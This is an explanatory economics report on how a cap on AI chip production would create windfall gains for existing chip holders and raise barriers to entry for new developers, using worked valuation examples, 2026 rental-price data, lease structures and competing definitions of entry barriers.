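# Windfall gains and barriers to entry when AI chip production is capped

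## What a chip production cap is and who holds AI compute today

A production cap on AI chips is a legal limit on how many new chips manufacturers may make in a given period. A government could set one for the factories on its own territory, or several governments could agree on one by treaty. No production cap is in force anywhere. In September 2026 President Trump turned down a looser proposal, from the AI industry itself, to slow the development of frontier models (Hsiao, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, 2026). People who favour a cap want it to slow the development of the most powerful AI systems. It would also make chips already in data centres harder to replace and so more valuable, and a company that had none would find it harder to get any.

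An AI chip is a processor built to do enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of what a neural network requires. Nvidia's graphics processing units are the best known, but Google also designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Developers need chips for training, which sets a model's internal numbers from data, and for inference, which means running the finished model. Both require many chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations, which would take the same chips eight years. Developers therefore train on thousands of chips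 in parallel. OpenAI also serves around a billion users, and Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that inference took roughly half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures computing power ("compute") in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100. By this measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues start from 16-bit speed instead, which can give different results for chips whose ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit speed differs from the H100's. Neither method accounts for memory or networking, which also affect how useful a chip is. A law that set a cap in H100-equivalents would have to specify the formula, which would give chip designers a reason to design around it.

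### How a cap differs from neighbouring rules

A limit on training runs restricts how developers use chips but not the number of chips. Scher and colleagues would forbid any run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this proposal with others, and those that name a ceiling set it at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. Such a limit reduces demand for large clusters, so on its own it would tend to lower the price of installed chips (those in use or ready for use).

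An export control decides which buyers and countries may have chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargo and requiring licences for five more. The Commerce Secretary has wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards (Wang, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, 2026). Factories can still make as many chips as before and sell them to other buyers, so chips become scarce in the places the rule covers and possibly a little cheaper elsewhere.

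A ban on use requires owners to switch off their chips, which destroys most of the chips' value. A production cap limits new supply but lets existing chips keep running. It is the only one of these rules that by itself raises the value of installed chips everywhere. Actual proposals combine these rules, which makes their effect on owners harder to predict.

### Grandfathering, scarcity rent and windfall

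Suppose a town has forty food vans, and the council decides to license no more but lets the current owners keep their licences. This is called grandfathering, where existing holders keep what they have, or receive rights in proportion to it, for free. As the town grows, the price of a lunch rises from $8 to $10, although the food costs no more to make. Competition from new vans would have prevented this increase. The extra $2 is a scarcity rent, the part of a price that exists only because supply is limited.

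An owner who sells 10,000 lunches a year now collects $20,000 a year in rent. If everyone expects the freeze to last three years, a buyer will pay up to $60,000 more for the van and its licence, though somewhat less in practice because money that arrives later is worth less. Economists use the term capitalisation when expected future rents become part of an asset's price today. The $60,000 is a windfall, a gain caused by the restriction rather than by anything the owner did. Any gain from improving the cooking and drawing more customers would not be a windfall.

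Unlike van licences, AI chips do not last. Scher and colleagues put their life at only a few years. If an owner only keeps the chips it has already installed, its gain shrinks as they age. If the law also gave the owner a share of future production in proportion to its past holdings, it would keep gaining for as long as the cap stood. Both arrangements count as grandfathering, but the second is far more generous.

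### What the proposals provide for existing owners

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes how a cap could work. Countries or blocs with chip industries would allot quotas to their own manufacturers, coordinated through an international agreement or an alliance of producers, and a chipmaker would need a licence to exceed a set threshold. Firms that cheated would face fines, lose their licences, or lose access to lithography tools and design software. The paper offers two models, the US Drug Enforcement Administration's quotas for controlled substances and OPEC's oil production targets. The drug agency bases its quotas on projected legitimate need, whereas OPEC's members hold back output in good part to support the price of oil.

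Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for production controls barely covers installed chips, so it effectively grandfathers them. They mention stockpiles only as one factor a government might weigh when it adjusts quotas. Elsewhere they suggest retrofitting existing chips with secure modules that count and limit operations, which would restrict what owners do with their chips but let them keep any windfall.

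In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty by Scher and colleagues for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would mainly limit AI training and research. Within 120 days, each member state would gather every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities open to inspection. Owners would keep their title, and a large data centre could stay where it was, in private hands. But the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

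Under the draft treaty, factories would keep producing chips while inspectors tracked each one from fabrication to installation, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop. The draft would ban all new production only as a fallback, if monitoring and anti-smuggling measures proved infeasible. The treaty's executive council could also cap total annual output at a level meant to replace ageing chips and permit "modest expansion for approved applications". The draft sets no figure for this cap and leaves its use to the council's discretion.

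The draft treaty could raise or lower the value of the chips that owners already hold. Its limit on output would raise their value, as would its restrictions on research into faster chip designs, because old chips would go out of date more slowly. The ban on large training runs would lower their value, as would the requirement that owners power down any hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify. The net effect depends on how much demand comes from work the treaty would still allow, mainly running existing models, and nobody has estimated that for this draft.

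Under the draft's compensation terms, governments could buy chips outright or offer inducements, such as subsidised electricity, to owners who move their chips into monitored sites. The terms include no charge on owners whose chips have gained in value. Sales between members would carry a presumption of approval, so an owner could sell chips and keep the gain. A government that bought chips at the market price after announcing a limit on output would pay more because of the scarcity it had caused.

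Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 taxonomy classifies the enforcement measures in eight proposals. Only two, the pair described above, would cap production; four of the other six would track production without limiting it. Owners would mostly declare their existing chips when their country joined an agreement, and authorities would monitor or dismantle any hidden capacity they found. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial frictions, so they do not address who would profit from a cap.

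Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to named companies. Another 1.12 million went to China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million to remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. A scheme that credits or charges owners according to how many chips they hold needs a register of holdings, and these figures suggest that the first version of that register would have gaps.

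### Who owns the chips and who uses them

A few companies own most of the AI chips that can be traced. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, the giant cloud and internet firms Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google held about a quarter, or five million H100-equivalents, largely in TPUs of its own design. Meta held about 2.3 million.

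These shares are approximate. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, leaves out smuggled chips, and may credit a technology company with data centres that outside investors partly own. The world total is also uncertain. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. The stock tripled during 2025, so two thirds of the world's compute that December was less than a year old, and the shares may have changed since.

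The companies that build the best-known models are often not the ones that own the chips. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates of use cover five developers:

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Almost all rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's |
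| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Almost all rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly Meta's, some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, less than 40% of the 16 million that were probably running. The rest goes to smaller developers, to customers running openly available models, and to uses largely unrelated to chatbots, such as the systems that choose advertisements and posts on Facebook and Instagram.

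Cost explains much of the split between the companies that own compute and those that use it. At the 2025 H100 price of about $31,000, Anthropic's compute would have cost about $37 billion to buy. The actual cost would be lower because newer chips deliver more speed per dollar, but Anthropic's annualised revenue at the start of 2026 was only $9 billion. Hyperscalers can buy chips with profits from older businesses, then rent them out, supply their own AI laboratories or run their own products on them. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, a competitor of Google DeepMind. In 2026, SpaceXAI also agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre (around 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year.

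Under a cap, the gain would go first to the owner of the chip. A tenant with a long fixed-price lease would keep some of it until the lease ran out, while a tenant whose lease was about to expire would pay more to renew. The term "incumbent holder" therefore has to cover any company or state that owns installed chips, or holds a long lease on them, when a cap takes effect.

### The decisions a designer faces

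Someone drafting a cap has to settle the following, roughly in this order, since the early choices narrow the later ones.

1. What to count, and how low to set the limit. The unit could be chips or H100-equivalents, and somebody has to divide the total among manufacturers.
2. What happens to installed chips. Owners might use them freely, use them under inspection, or have to switch some of them off.
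3. How large the windfall and the barrier to newcomers are likely to be. Much of the evidence will come from companies with a stake in the answer.
4. The baseline, meaning the date or period whose holdings determine what each party may keep or receive, and whether leased chips and unfilled orders count as holdings.
5. Who gets the chips that factories may still make: existing holders in proportion to their past share, the highest bidders, or newcomers with a reserved portion.
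6. Whether existing holders owe anything for their gain, and if they do, how to collect it.
7. Whether holders must keep their chips in use, or open them to others on regulated terms.
8. How the cap ends. By then some owners will have bought chips at the inflated price, and lifting the cap will cost them money.

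## Estimating the windfall on chips already installed

A chip that its owner rents out is worth what it will earn over the rest of its life, after running costs, with later money counting for less. In symbols:

V = Σ (pₜ − c) × h ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ, summed from t = 1 to t = T

V is the chip's value today, pₜ is the hourly rent in year t, c is the hourly running cost (electricity, cooling, space and staff), and h is the number of hours per year that somebody pays for. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return an investor demands for waiting and bearing risk. T is the last year in which rent exceeds running cost. After that, running the chip loses money, so the owner will retire it even if it still works.

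The windfall is V with the cap minus V without it. Nobody can observe both, because once a cap is in force, the rents that would have prevailed without it can only be estimated. Holders will dispute the estimate if money depends on it. The formula also takes future rents as given. How much a cap raises rents depends on how tight it is, how quickly demand grows and how well developers learn to manage with fewer chips, so a designer should try a range of rents rather than rely on one forecast.

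### A worked example

To illustrate, suppose a chip rents for $2.50 an hour in its first year and costs $0.80 an hour to run. Customers pay for 80% of the hours in a year (7,008 hours), and the owner discounts at 10%. Without a cap, better chips keep arriving and rent falls by 25% a year. In the fifth year it would be $0.79, a cent below running cost, so the owner retires the chip after four. With a cap, rent stays at $2.50 for seven years, until the hardware wears out.

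| Year | Rent without cap | Profit without cap, in today's money | Profit with cap, in today's money | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.50 | $10,800 | $10,800 | $0 |
| 2 | $1.88 | $6,200 | $9,800 | $3,600 |
| 3 | $1.41 | $3,200 | $9,000 | $5,800 |
| 4 | $1.05 | $1,200 | $8,100 | $6,900 |
| 5 | retired | – | $7,400 | $7,400 |
| 6 | retired | – | $6,700 | $6,700 |
| 7 | retired | – | $6,100 | $6,100 |
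| Total (before rounding) | | $21,500 | $58,000 | $36,500 |

About $16,300 of the gain comes from higher rent in years two to four. The other $20,200 comes from three more years of rent on a chip that would otherwise have been scrapped. Comparing rents only over the chip's normal life would leave out more than half of the windfall.

In this example, the cap makes the chip worth nearly three times as much just by keeping its rent from falling. Because the rent stays flat, a regulator who watched a rental index might conclude that holders had gained nothing.

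The result is sensitive to almost every input. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Change to the example | Value without cap | Value with cap | Windfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $21,500 | $58,000 | $36,500 |
| Rent jumps to $3.00 under the cap and stays there | $21,500 | $75,100 | $53,600 |
| Customers pay for 90% of hours under the cap | $21,500 | $65,300 | $43,800 |
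| Without a cap, rent falls 18% a year and the chip lasts six years | $27,400 | $58,000 | $30,600 |
| Discount rate of 20% | $18,500 | $42,900 | $24,500 |
| Rent falls 10% a year under the cap | $21,500 | $38,800 | $17,300 |
| The cap ends after three years and rent drops at once to its uncapped path | $21,500 | $30,800 | $9,400 |

The last row matters most for someone designing a cap. A cap that everyone expects to end after three years gives holders about a quarter of the gain they would get from one that outlasts the chip. The row slightly understates the gain from the temporary cap, because factories would need time to catch up and rents would fall gradually.

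If each of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate gained as much as the chip in the example, the windfall would be around $580 billion. The other rows give totals from $150 billion to $860 billion. Installed chips vary in age and design, so these totals indicate only the windfall's order of magnitude.

### Choosing the rents that would have prevailed anyway

The 25% annual price decline in the example lies between two measures of past declines. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, reports in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* that one-year H100 contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. The midpoint fell by about a fifth a year. The firm's composite index, which blends prices from many clouds and marketplaces with its contract surveys, fell by about a third a year, from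 $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.84 in October 2025.

Lease prices also indicate how the parties expect rents to change. If a five-year lease costs much less per hour than a one-month lease, they expect rents to fall. Ornn, a company that tracks chip rents, makes this comparison for several Nvidia models in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026). The paper implies that an H100 will rent for 47% of today's one-month price in the fourth and fifth years of a lease. The figure is 31% for the B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, and 74% for the A100, which dates from 2020. In the worked example it is 37%.

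These forward prices are analysts' estimates, not offers to trade, and they already reflect whatever shortage the analysts expected in 2026. But they show that a single rate of decline will not fit every chip. The A100 has already lost most of the value it could lose to newer designs, so a cap would prevent a smaller percentage fall in its price. A designer who uses such prices should take them from before the cap became likely, since a contract signed after a leak or an announcement would include part of the windfall in the "no cap" price.

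### How rents moved in the shortage of 2026

The example assumes that owners can keep earning rent from old chips when chips are scarce. The 2026 shortage tested this assumption without a legal cap on production. Rents had fallen throughout 2025, and many people expected them to keep falling. In theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, the head of the price-data company Silicon Data recalls being asked why anyone needed an index for a price that would only go down.

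Then demand overtook supply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that on-demand chips of every type had sold out by March, that half the suppliers the firm approached had no H100s or H200s to rent, and that customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some owners renewed H100 leases at the rate they had charged two or three years earlier. The shortage continued into August, when the chip-rental company CoreWeave told analysts that its near-term capacity was effectively sold out (Gerut 2026).

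The Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 reported later figures from Silicon Data in *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), as did the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 in *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a weekly figure for the H200.

| Chip | Period | Change in hourly rent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | March to September 2026 | Short-term rent up 20% | Ornn |
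| H100 (2022) | October 2025 to March 2026 | One-year contracts up almost 40%, from $1.70 to $2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| H100 | Year to November 2026 | Index up nearly 60%, to about $3.11 | 星島日報 |
| H200 | Week to 28 November 2026 | Up 14.7%, to $6.88 | EconoTimes |
| B200 | May to November 2026 | Short-term rent up 28%, one-year contracts 22%, two-year contracts 14% | 钛媒体 |

The A100 gives the clearest evidence that part of the windfall comes from chips staying in use longer. According to Ornn, the share of listed A100s that were rented rose from 74% to 90% in six months, even though suppliers listed 13% more of them. CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. In the formula, T and h both rose along with the rent.

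The B200 figures also show that short-term rents rose twice as much as rents on two-year contracts. Buyers were paying a premium to get chips immediately and expected the shortage to ease later. Under a production cap with no end date, they would expect much less easing, so rents on long contracts would probably rise as much as short-term rents.

The estimate depends on which current rent goes into the formula. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed H100 rentals, at $2.74 an hour, with a median advertised price of $3.53. With seven years of flat rent and the example's other inputs, that $0.79 gap is worth about $27,000 a chip. The estimate also depends on when the rent is measured. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the H100's rent on Ornn's index rose 22% in the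 month to 7 September, after swinging between the mid-$2 range and more than $3. Average prices from deals completed over several months would be much harder to dispute or manipulate than a single day's quotation.

### Scarce chips, growing demand and tight credit

Only part of the 2026 increase in rents resembles the effect of a cap. Demand grew very quickly. SemiAnalysis points to Anthropic, whose annualised revenue nearly tripled in one quarter to over $25 billion, and to software agents that run many steps at once. Stronger demand raises rents with or without a cap. Normally, chipmakers would respond to higher rents by producing more chips until competition brought rents back down. A cap limits that response, so the windfall is the part of the increase that competition from new supply would have removed.

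Supply was hard to expand in 2026, for reasons that changed during the year. The main bottleneck had been data-centre space in 2025. By early 2026 it was chip production, and by the middle of the year finance had become one of the largest obstacles (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, 2026). As memory prices rose, server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost, and some operators postponed or abandoned new clusters. For someone who already owned chips, all these obstacles had the same effect as a mild cap.

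The effect of tight credit is the hardest to separate out. If lenders will advance less money against chips, companies that would have bought them have to rent instead, so rents rise even though the number of chips hasn't fallen. 星島日報 cites the financial site ZeroHedge for the view that this explains some of the rise in H100 rents in late 2026. But expensive credit also raises the discount rate in the formula, which lowers what a buyer will pay for a given stream of rent. Resale prices of used chips should therefore help distinguish the two explanations, since a shortage of chips should raise both rents and resale prices, while a shortage of credit should raise rents and hold resale prices down. Nvidia's share price almost halved between October and late November while H100 rents were climbing, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because a cap would also reduce the number of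 chips Nvidia could sell, so its shares might fall in either case.

At the end of November, the reverse happened in part of the market. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, as summarised by the Chinese news service 财联社 in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), reported that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30 to 40% within weeks. SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, although Elon Musk said that rents for large training clusters were still rising.

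财联社 gives two reasons: new US export controls had left a temporary surplus of chips in the American market, and higher financing costs and slow data-centre construction had reduced demand. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic had returned chips. Other measures barely changed or moved in the opposite direction. Ornn's short-term B200 rent fell by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, but the EconoTimes figure for the same chip rose by 4.7% in the week to 28 November.

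The drop strengthens the case for the mechanism, since rents fell when chips became easier to get. But a windfall estimate made in early November from long-contract prices would have been far too high by December, so a law that fixes a figure would need a way to revise it.

### Singapore's pause on new data centres

Unlike these bottlenecks, Singapore's limit on new data centres was imposed by law. In 2019 the government stopped releasing state land for data centres and stopped new data-centre development on state land it had already let, because data centres used so much electricity (about 7% of the national total in 2020). Existing centres kept operating. The government ended the pause in 2022, then invited bids for a small amount of new capacity and awarded about 80 megawatts to four bidders in 2023.

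In 2023, the property firm CBRE put vacancy below 2%, with less than 4 megawatts available in the whole market. It found that mid-sized customers paid $300 to $450 a month per kilowatt, the highest rents among the large markets it surveyed, compared with $115 to $125 in Chicago. Owners of existing buildings could charge these prices without fearing that a new competitor would open nearby.

The pause explains the lack of planned construction better than it explains the rent. Scarce land and expensive electricity already made Singapore a costly location before 2019, and the pandemic raised demand for cloud services everywhere. Operators could also build across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor, and many did, which limited how much owners in Singapore could charge. If customers could rent computing power abroad, that would similarly limit what chip owners could charge under a national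 cap. An international cap would remove that option and so produce a larger rent. However, a building keeps its value for decades, while even a well-protected chip is close to the end of its life after about seven years.

### Why the accounts do not show the gain

Under US accounting rules, a company's balance sheet records a server at its purchase price minus depreciation, which spreads that price over the server's estimated life. The company must write the server down if it loses value unexpectedly but may not write it up if it gains value, so the balance sheet would not show a windfall on chips already installed.

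Suppose the owner in the worked example paid $21,500 for its chip and writes it off over six years. After one year, the chip's book value is $17,900. If a cap holds rent at $2.50, the six remaining years of profit are worth $51,900. The $34,000 difference will appear in the accounts gradually as higher profits, or all at once if the owner sells the chip. A levy or register that relied on book value would therefore miss nearly all of the windfall, and would value a fully written-off chip at zero while it was still earning rent.

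Companies also choose different lives for similar equipment. Their annual filings published in 2025 gave the following.

| Company | Accounting life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Five years for some servers, six for the rest | Cut from six years in January 2025, because AI hardware was changing faster |
| Meta | Five and a half years for most servers | Raised from five in January 2025 |
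| Alphabet | Six years | Raised from four in 2023 |
| Microsoft | Up to six years | Raised from four in mid-2022 |
| CoreWeave | Six years | In use since 2023 |

Amazon and Meta changed their depreciation periods in opposite directions in the same month. Assuming a longer life raises the profits a company reports now, because a $31,000 chip adds about $5,200 to annual expenses if depreciated over six years but $10,300 if depreciated over three. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, argued in November 2025 that the large cloud companies were assuming lives that were too long, given that Nvidia now releases a new design about once a year. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

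The companies respond that old chips are still heavily used, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100s sold six years earlier were still fully used. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said that a batch of H100s whose contract had expired found a new customer at 95% of the original price. By the third quarter of 2026, he was reporting that prices for both older chip families had risen 30 to 50% in three months.

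So far, rents have supported the companies' position more than Burry's. But both replies describe chips during a shortage, when almost any working processor finds a customer, so they are weak evidence of how long the same chips would last if supply caught up. SemiAnalysis itself notes that higher rents lengthen a chip's economic life. A cap would therefore make long accounting lives accurate, even if they were unrealistic when the companies chose them. This is why a six-year accounting life should be checked against rents before it is used in the "no cap" half of the calculation. Using six years in the worked example, with a fall of 18% a year, reduces the windfall by about $6,000.

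### Who ends up with the money

The owner of a chip may not receive all of the gain that the formula estimates. Suppose that in the worked example a tenant had signed a four-year lease just before the cap, at the rents everyone then expected: $2.50, $1.88, $1.41 and $1.05. The tenant now pays less than the market rate and keeps the whole $16,300 from higher rents. The owner gets the chip back in year five and collects the $20,200 from its longer life. If the lease had run only two years, the tenant would have kept $3,600 and the owner almost $33,000.

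Actual contracts vary widely in length. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly price of a megawatt of AI computing across contracts disclosed by data-centre companies. The price was about $40 million for commitments of three to six months, more than $20 million for three-year contracts, and between $9.7 million and $18.7 million for contracts of five years or more. The comparison mixes different chips, signing dates and customers, so not all of the difference is due to length. Still, a customer that signed a long lease early holds something valuable. Microsoft pays the data-centre company IREN $9.7 million per megawatt-year, while the bank HSBC estimates that cloud companies of Microsoft's size earn $17 million to $18 million per megawatt-year. HSBC attributes the difference to shorter contracts, general cloud services and a broad base of smaller customers, so only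 some of it can be scarcity rent.

Tenants can also collect the windfall by subletting the chips instead of using them. SemiAnalysis heard in early 2026 of tenants dividing up their clusters and subletting the pieces. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* found start-ups doing much the same later that year, because they seemed to have rented too much. A charge on registered owners alone would miss these gains and bill owners for money they never received.

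A lease may bind the chips' owner for much less time than its stated term. SpaceX's contracts to supply Anthropic and Google run to 2029, but after an initial period either side can leave with 90 days' notice. If a cap pushed rents up, SpaceX could give notice and ask for more, so Anthropic's protection would last only months. A rule that treats long leases as holdings should therefore be based on how long the owner is bound.

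Lenders get little of the gain. Nishball and colleagues report that banks usually lend 70 to 80% of the value of the chips. On a chip worth $21,500, a 75% loan leaves the owner's shareholders with a stake of about $5,400. If a cap adds $36,500 to the chip's value, their stake rises to $41,900, almost eight times what it was. The bank is still owed about $16,100 plus interest, though it can be more confident of getting it back. Companies that put in less of their own money and borrow the rest therefore gain more relative to what they invested.

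Nvidia has arranged to receive a share of these gains. Under a programme that Nishball and colleagues describe, it guarantees smaller cloud companies a minimum rent for about six years and takes part of anything they earn above it. In their example, a cloud company charges $6.75 an hour and the guaranteed minimum is $3.68. Nvidia takes 40% of the $3.07 difference, or $1.23, and the cloud company keeps $5.52. If a cap raised the hourly rent by a dollar, Nvidia would receive 40 cents more, offsetting a little of what it lost by selling fewer chips.

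A company such as Google, which uses many of its own chips, may receive no extra rent. It gains a cost advantage instead, because its competitors now pay more for chips like those it already has. The formula still applies, since the company could rent its chips out at the new price, but a tax authority would have no invoice showing the gain.

The shareholders who gain are those who own the stock when investors first come to expect the cap. Anyone who buys later pays a price that already includes the expected rents, so they earn an ordinary return and could lose money if the cap ends early. However, the stock market may be slow to adjust. In early 2026, with rents rising and capacity sold out, SemiAnalysis noted that shares of CoreWeave and two of its rivals were near the bottom of their six-to-twelve-month range.

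## Judging how far a cap shuts out new developers

A newcomer has to pay more for chips under a cap. Whether that counts as a barrier to entry depends on the definition, and anyone defending or attacking a cap can pick the definition that suits them.

### Two definitions of a barrier to entry

The economist Joe Bain published the first thorough study of barriers to entry in 1956. He defined a barrier as anything that lets established firms keep earning above-normal profits without attracting new competitors, including economies of scale and the need for a lot of capital. George Stigler's narrower definition, from 1968, counts only costs that a firm entering the industry must bear and the firms already in it do not. If an established firm spent a million dollars building its reputation and a newcomer could do the same for that amount, Stigler would see no barrier.

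A cap is a barrier to entry by Bain's definition as soon as it holds production below what buyers want. Chip owners then earn more than a normal return, and the law stops anyone from making the extra chips that would bring returns back down to normal.

Under Stigler's definition, the size of the barrier depends on which costs count. The competition-policy centre CentroCompetencia notes that economists disagree about whether the definition covers costs that established firms do not pay now or only costs that they never paid. The chip in the worked example was worth $21,500 without a cap and $58,000 with one. If the definition covers costs that incumbents do not pay now, the newcomer's whole $58,000 is a barrier, because an incumbent already has its chip. If it covers only costs that incumbents never paid, the barrier is the extra $36,500. If cost includes what an owner gives up, there is no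 barrier, because an incumbent that keeps its chip forgoes the $58,000 it could have sold it for.

Carlton (2004), in *Why Barriers to Entry are Barriers to Understanding*, gives an example close to a chip cap. A government limits an industry to 100 firms, and the licences trade on an open market. Every firm can buy a licence at the same price and earns a normal return, so there is no barrier by Stigler's definition, even though the law restricts entry. Carlton would rather ask how long entry takes, and how much of a price rise it will undo within two or five years. US merger guidelines at the time treated entry as timely if it came within about two years. Carlton's questions are also the better ones to ask about a chip cap, because if newcomers need ten years to catch up and chips last seven, it makes little difference that they would catch up eventually.

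### Why expensive chips alone do not favour incumbents

Suppose Google owns a chip that would rent for $2.50 an hour under a cap, and uses it for an internal project worth $2 an hour. Google loses 50 cents an hour by not renting the chip out. A start-up whose project is worth $3 an hour could pay the market rent and still gain 50 cents an hour. If owners always rented to the highest bidder, and any company with a good project could raise the money, the cap would make Google's shareholders richer without giving Google's products any advantage over the start-up's.

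In practice, incumbents have more money to bid with. In the worked example, a bank that lends 75% of a chip's value could lend about $27,000 more per chip once a cap took effect. An owner of 100,000 such chips could borrow another $2.7 billion to buy more chips, while a start-up has no chips to pledge. Incumbents have the same advantage in Alaska's halibut fishery, where regulators gave the first holders their catch quotas for free. According to the North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota Management* (2016), those holders can borrow against their quota or use the income from it to buy more quota. Newcomers have to offer lenders something else, such as a boat or a house. Investors have heavily financed OpenAI and Anthropic although neither owns many chips, so a lack of collateral probably matters most for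 companies without revenue.

A newcomer also needs many chips at once. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates, was using about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Only part of that compute goes into the training runs that produce finished models. Denain and Wu, who looked at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai after their stock-market listings, point out that companies first use compute for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. A newcomer therefore needs far more compute than its final training run uses.

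At the worked example's values, a fleet the size of SpaceXAI's would cost $13 billion without a cap and $36 billion with one. A new developer might also struggle to find that many chips at any price. The fleet would have taken less than 5% of the roughly 13 million H100-equivalents sold in 2025. If a cap held annual output to a tenth of the 16 million then running, the same fleet would take 38% of a year's production.

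Finally, an incumbent can refuse to rent chips to a competitor. Without a cap, this achieves little because the competitor can order new chips from Nvidia, and the incumbent can lose money if its chips sit idle. Under a tight cap, refusal is more effective because new chips are harder to get, and it costs the incumbent little because customers who don't compete with it are waiting to rent the same chips for nearly the same price.

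Refusing to rent chips to competitors shuts them out only if most chip owners do it, and each owner has a reason to let the others bear the cost. Google and SpaceX both rent chips to Anthropic, which competes with them, though they might behave differently if Anthropic couldn't rent elsewhere. Whether newcomers can rent from cloud companies needs to be checked separately.

### How long an early lead lasts

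The number of chips already installed and the number made each year determine how quickly new production dilutes an early lead. If S is the installed stock when the cap begins and F is the number of new units per year, then after t years the old chips make up this share of the total:

share = S ÷ (S + F × t)

The table starts from 100 installed units and assumes that none wear out.

| New units a year | Old chips' share after 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
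|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 25 | 67% | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 83% | 71% | 63% |
| 0 (production halt) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For comparison, the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, today's chips would be 11% of the total after two years and about 1% after four. Even the loosest cap in the table makes an early lead last much longer than it would at that growth rate.

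The old chips' share falls to one half after S ÷ F years, which is two years with 50 new units a year and ten years with 10. A chip lasts seven years in the worked example, so under the tighter cap the lead ends when the old chips wear out, before newcomers can catch up. By then the total stock has also shrunk to 70 units, which is seven years' production at 10 units a year. Under a complete halt, newcomers can enter only by buying or renting old chips, and hardly any are left after about seven years.

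If a cap began soon, chip wear would change the earlier columns only a little, because most installed chips are new enough to still be running four years later.

The cap's unit matters more. Suppose the cap limits the number of chips rather than H100-equivalents, and each new chip is twice as fast as the old ones. Ten new chips a year then add 20 units of compute, and the old stock's share of compute after four years is 56% instead of 71%.

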